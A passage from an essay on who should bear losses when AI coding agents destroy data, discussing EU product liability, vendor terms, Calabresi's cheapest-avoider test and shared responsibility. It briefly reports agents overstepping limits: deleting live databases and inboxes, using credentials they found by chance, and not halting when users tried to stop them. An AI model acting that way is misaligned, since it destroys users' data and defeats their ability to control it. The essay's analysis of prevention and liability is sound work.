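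Anthropic's experiment, in which most of the paid testers approved a dangerous command, was close to one of these tests. Under the medical rules, a manufacturer with that result couldn't just tell users to read more carefully. Those rules don't cover coding agents, but Anthropic still chose to give the check to a classifier.

They would also be difficult to apply in full. The maker of an infusion pump can list nearly everything a nurse will do with it, while a coding agent accepts any request a user can put into words. A vendor could still test situations that recur across tasks, such as when the agent displays a deletion request, condenses a long session or is interrupted by a user trying to stop it. If OpenClaw's makers had asked 15 people to stop a running agent in a hurry, at least one of them would very likely have typed something other than "stop" alone.

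### Product liability and a vendor's terms

The European Union has gone further and given consumers a right to compensation. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person has to show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her damage. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

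A court judging whether a product is defective must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, say this includes foreseeable misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. They add that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. An agent vendor would therefore have trouble defending itself by arguing that a user wrote a short prompt, especially if its own guide had said that prompts needn't be perfect.

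A court can still reduce or refuse compensation if the user's own fault and a defect together caused the damage. A judge could therefore treat "you should have prompted better" as an argument about how much to deduct. Court is a better place for that argument than a forum thread, because the vendor has to defend its product in the same hearing. The court can also order the vendor to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

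The directive's biggest limit is that it covers the destruction of data only if the owner doesn't use the data for professional purposes, and only individuals can claim. Under it, PocketOS couldn't recover the cost of its lost bookings, the law professor couldn't recover the value of his lecture notes, and the programmer's company would get nothing for its credentials. Someone who lost her family photographs might have a claim, unless she could restore them from a backup free of charge. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which might include an agent like OpenClaw. So compensation for most of the publicised losses would still depend on contracts and national law.

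The contracts favour vendors. In its consumer terms, as revised in 2025, Anthropic warns that an agent's actions may contain errors or differ from what the user intended. It also limits its total liability, as far as local law allows, to $100 or the user's last six months of fees, whichever is higher. A subscriber who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120, however much data she had lost. In the EU, a company can't use its terms to escape a claim under the new directive.

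Treating such a clause as an admission that the product is bad would be unfair, because a company that charges $20 a month can't insure every database its customers might connect to an agent. But vendors sometimes accept risks that worry their customers. Clatterbuck and colleagues praise Google for promising to take on the legal risk if someone brings a copyright claim against a user of its Duet AI assistant. They want developers to state plainly what they will and won't answer for, and to publish track records as pension plans report investment returns. An AI travel agent's record might include the percentage of flights its users missed. A vendor of coding agents could publish how often its agent deleted something the user wanted to keep.

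### Who could have prevented it most cheaply

Contracts and statutes describe who pays now, but in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a test for who should pay. He argued that the law should aim to minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them, and that one way to do this is to put the loss on whoever could avoid it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take the precaution. In later work with Jon Hirschoff, he asked who was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison.

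Suppose that users of a coding agent make a million clean-up requests a year, that one in 10,000 destroys something, and that the average loss is $5,000. The losses total $500,000 a year. Users could spend a minute copying their folders before each request, which would cost 50 cents per request at $30 an hour and prevent 90% of the losses. Or the agent vendor could spend $100,000 a year on moving deleted files to a recoverable bin, which would prevent 80%.

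| Precaution | Annual cost | Losses prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every user copies her folder | $500,000 | $450,000 | −$50,000 |
| The vendor adds a recoverable bin | $100,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 |

A critic who blames the user after a deletion overlooks the 9,999 other users who would have spent a minute making a copy for nothing so that one could save $5,000. Across all 10,000, the time spent copying is worth more than the $5,000 it saves, so the vendor should add a bin for deleted data.

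This doesn't excuse every user. If a folder holds something worth $500,000, a one-in-10,000 chance of losing it costs $50 on average, so the owner should spend 50 cents on a copy. If a copy prevents 90% of the losses that would otherwise occur, copying is worthwhile for folders worth more than about $5,600 without the bin and about $28,000 with it. A safer product therefore reduces what anyone can reasonably expect of an ordinary user, but someone who knows her data is unusually valuable still has to protect it.

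The figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Applying the test to the four best-known incidents takes some judgement, because none of the companies has published what its precautions cost.

| Incident | Who could best foresee the harm | Cheapest prevention | Who should change what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Replit, which ran both the agent and the database | Keeping the agent away from the live database | Replit should separate the databases by default and enforce a code freeze in software |
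| Kiro | Amazon, as employer and as maker of the agent | A narrower role, or a second person's approval | Amazon should review roles before engineers lend them to agents; the engineer should keep approval requests on for live systems |
| PocketOS | Railway for the token, Anthropic and Cursor for an agent that searches for credentials | A delay before deletions become final | Railway should delay every deletion and offer narrower tokens; Cursor should stop its agent using credentials it finds by chance; Crane should keep a backup elsewhere |
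| Yue's inbox | OpenClaw's makers, who knew how the harness condenses sessions | Withholding permission to delete until the user grants it | OpenClaw's makers should make that the default and let any message containing "stop" halt the agent; Yue should withhold the permission during a trial |

Better prompting by the user does not appear anywhere in the last column. Lemkin and Yue had already written the obvious prohibitions, and the other two incidents depended on permissions. The only changes listed for users are to backups or settings.

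The Kiro entry is the least certain because Amazon has disclosed little about the engineer's settings. If he had both widened the role and turned off the approval requests, he would be listed first in the second column. The Yue entry holds whether or not compaction caused the deletion.

Calabresi's test aims to prevent future losses and doesn't settle who deserves blame. It could put a loss on a company that had done nothing wrong, because the company could fix the problem cheaply. Some people will find that unfair. Porter and colleagues separate blame from liability, which makes the result easier to accept, because a company can pay for a loss or redesign a product without anyone calling it careless. The test also has to allow for users' behaviour. If vendors paid for everything, some users would stop making backups, which is a good reason to reduce a careless user's compensation, as the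 European directive does.

### Whether dividing responsibility makes it disappear

An obvious objection is that if five parties are responsible, each can blame the other four, and no one is held responsible. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons, which Clatterbuck and colleagues restate for AI agents. The argument is that neither the developers nor the user can control what an autonomous system does, and it makes no sense to hold the system itself responsible, so nobody may be responsible for the outcome.

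Nyholm replies that an AI system rarely acts alone. He compares it to a child who robs a bank while an adult supervises and stands ready to give orders. The child does most of the work, but the adult bears most or all of the responsibility. An AI agent similarly acts within an arrangement that people designed and supervise. The reply shows that somebody is responsible, though with an AI agent that might be the user, her employer or the vendor. Park's "responsibility gap" is often a similar practical problem. People can't find out whose decision mattered because nobody recorded who set the limits.

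Blaming one person doesn't reliably hold people accountable either. In 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Porter and colleagues accept that the safety driver had been negligent, but only she faced criminal punishment. Uber faced no charge, despite well-documented engineering failures. They call someone in the driver's position a "liability sink", because the nearest person is often the easiest to pursue.

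Responsibility can be divided without becoming vague if each party has its own duty. For example, a rule could require the database host to keep deleted data for 48 hours, the employer to decide which credentials an agent can reach, and the user to name anything irreplaceable. Nobody has a specific task under a general rule such as "everyone must take care with deletions." With separate duties, an investigator can check whether each party did its part, and if two of them failed, both are at fault.

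The victim also needs to be paid without having to prove everybody's exact share. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the European directive makes each of them liable for all of it. The victim can claim the full amount from one company, which then has to recover the others' shares. Exact shares can be set, as the jury in the Cali case showed.

Britain's rules on payment fraud are the closest example of a working division of responsibility. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment against Fiona Philipp, said that lawmakers, not judges, should decide whether to move such losses from victims to banks. Parliament had just passed an act to do that for some payments within Britain, though not for international transfers like hers. Since October 2024 banks have had to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that sent the money and the bank that received it normally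 pay half each. A bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless she was vulnerable. A customer who made an ordinary mistake can still claim, and she doesn't have to wait for anyone to decide which bank was more to blame.

A scheme like this would be harder to set up for AI agents. Banks know how much money left an account, but a user can easily exaggerate the value of a lost folder. A payment also passes through a few regulated companies, while an agent's deletion may involve an open-source harness, a model from another country and a database host that never knew an agent was connected. Lawmakers could start with the simpler cases, where one company supplies both the agent and the storage.

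Without such a scheme, someone with authority has to divide responsibility. After most agent incidents, no investigator collects the logs and no court hears the case, and the vendor's terms may cap a claim below the cost of a lawyer's letter. The user then bears the whole loss by default, because her data was lost.
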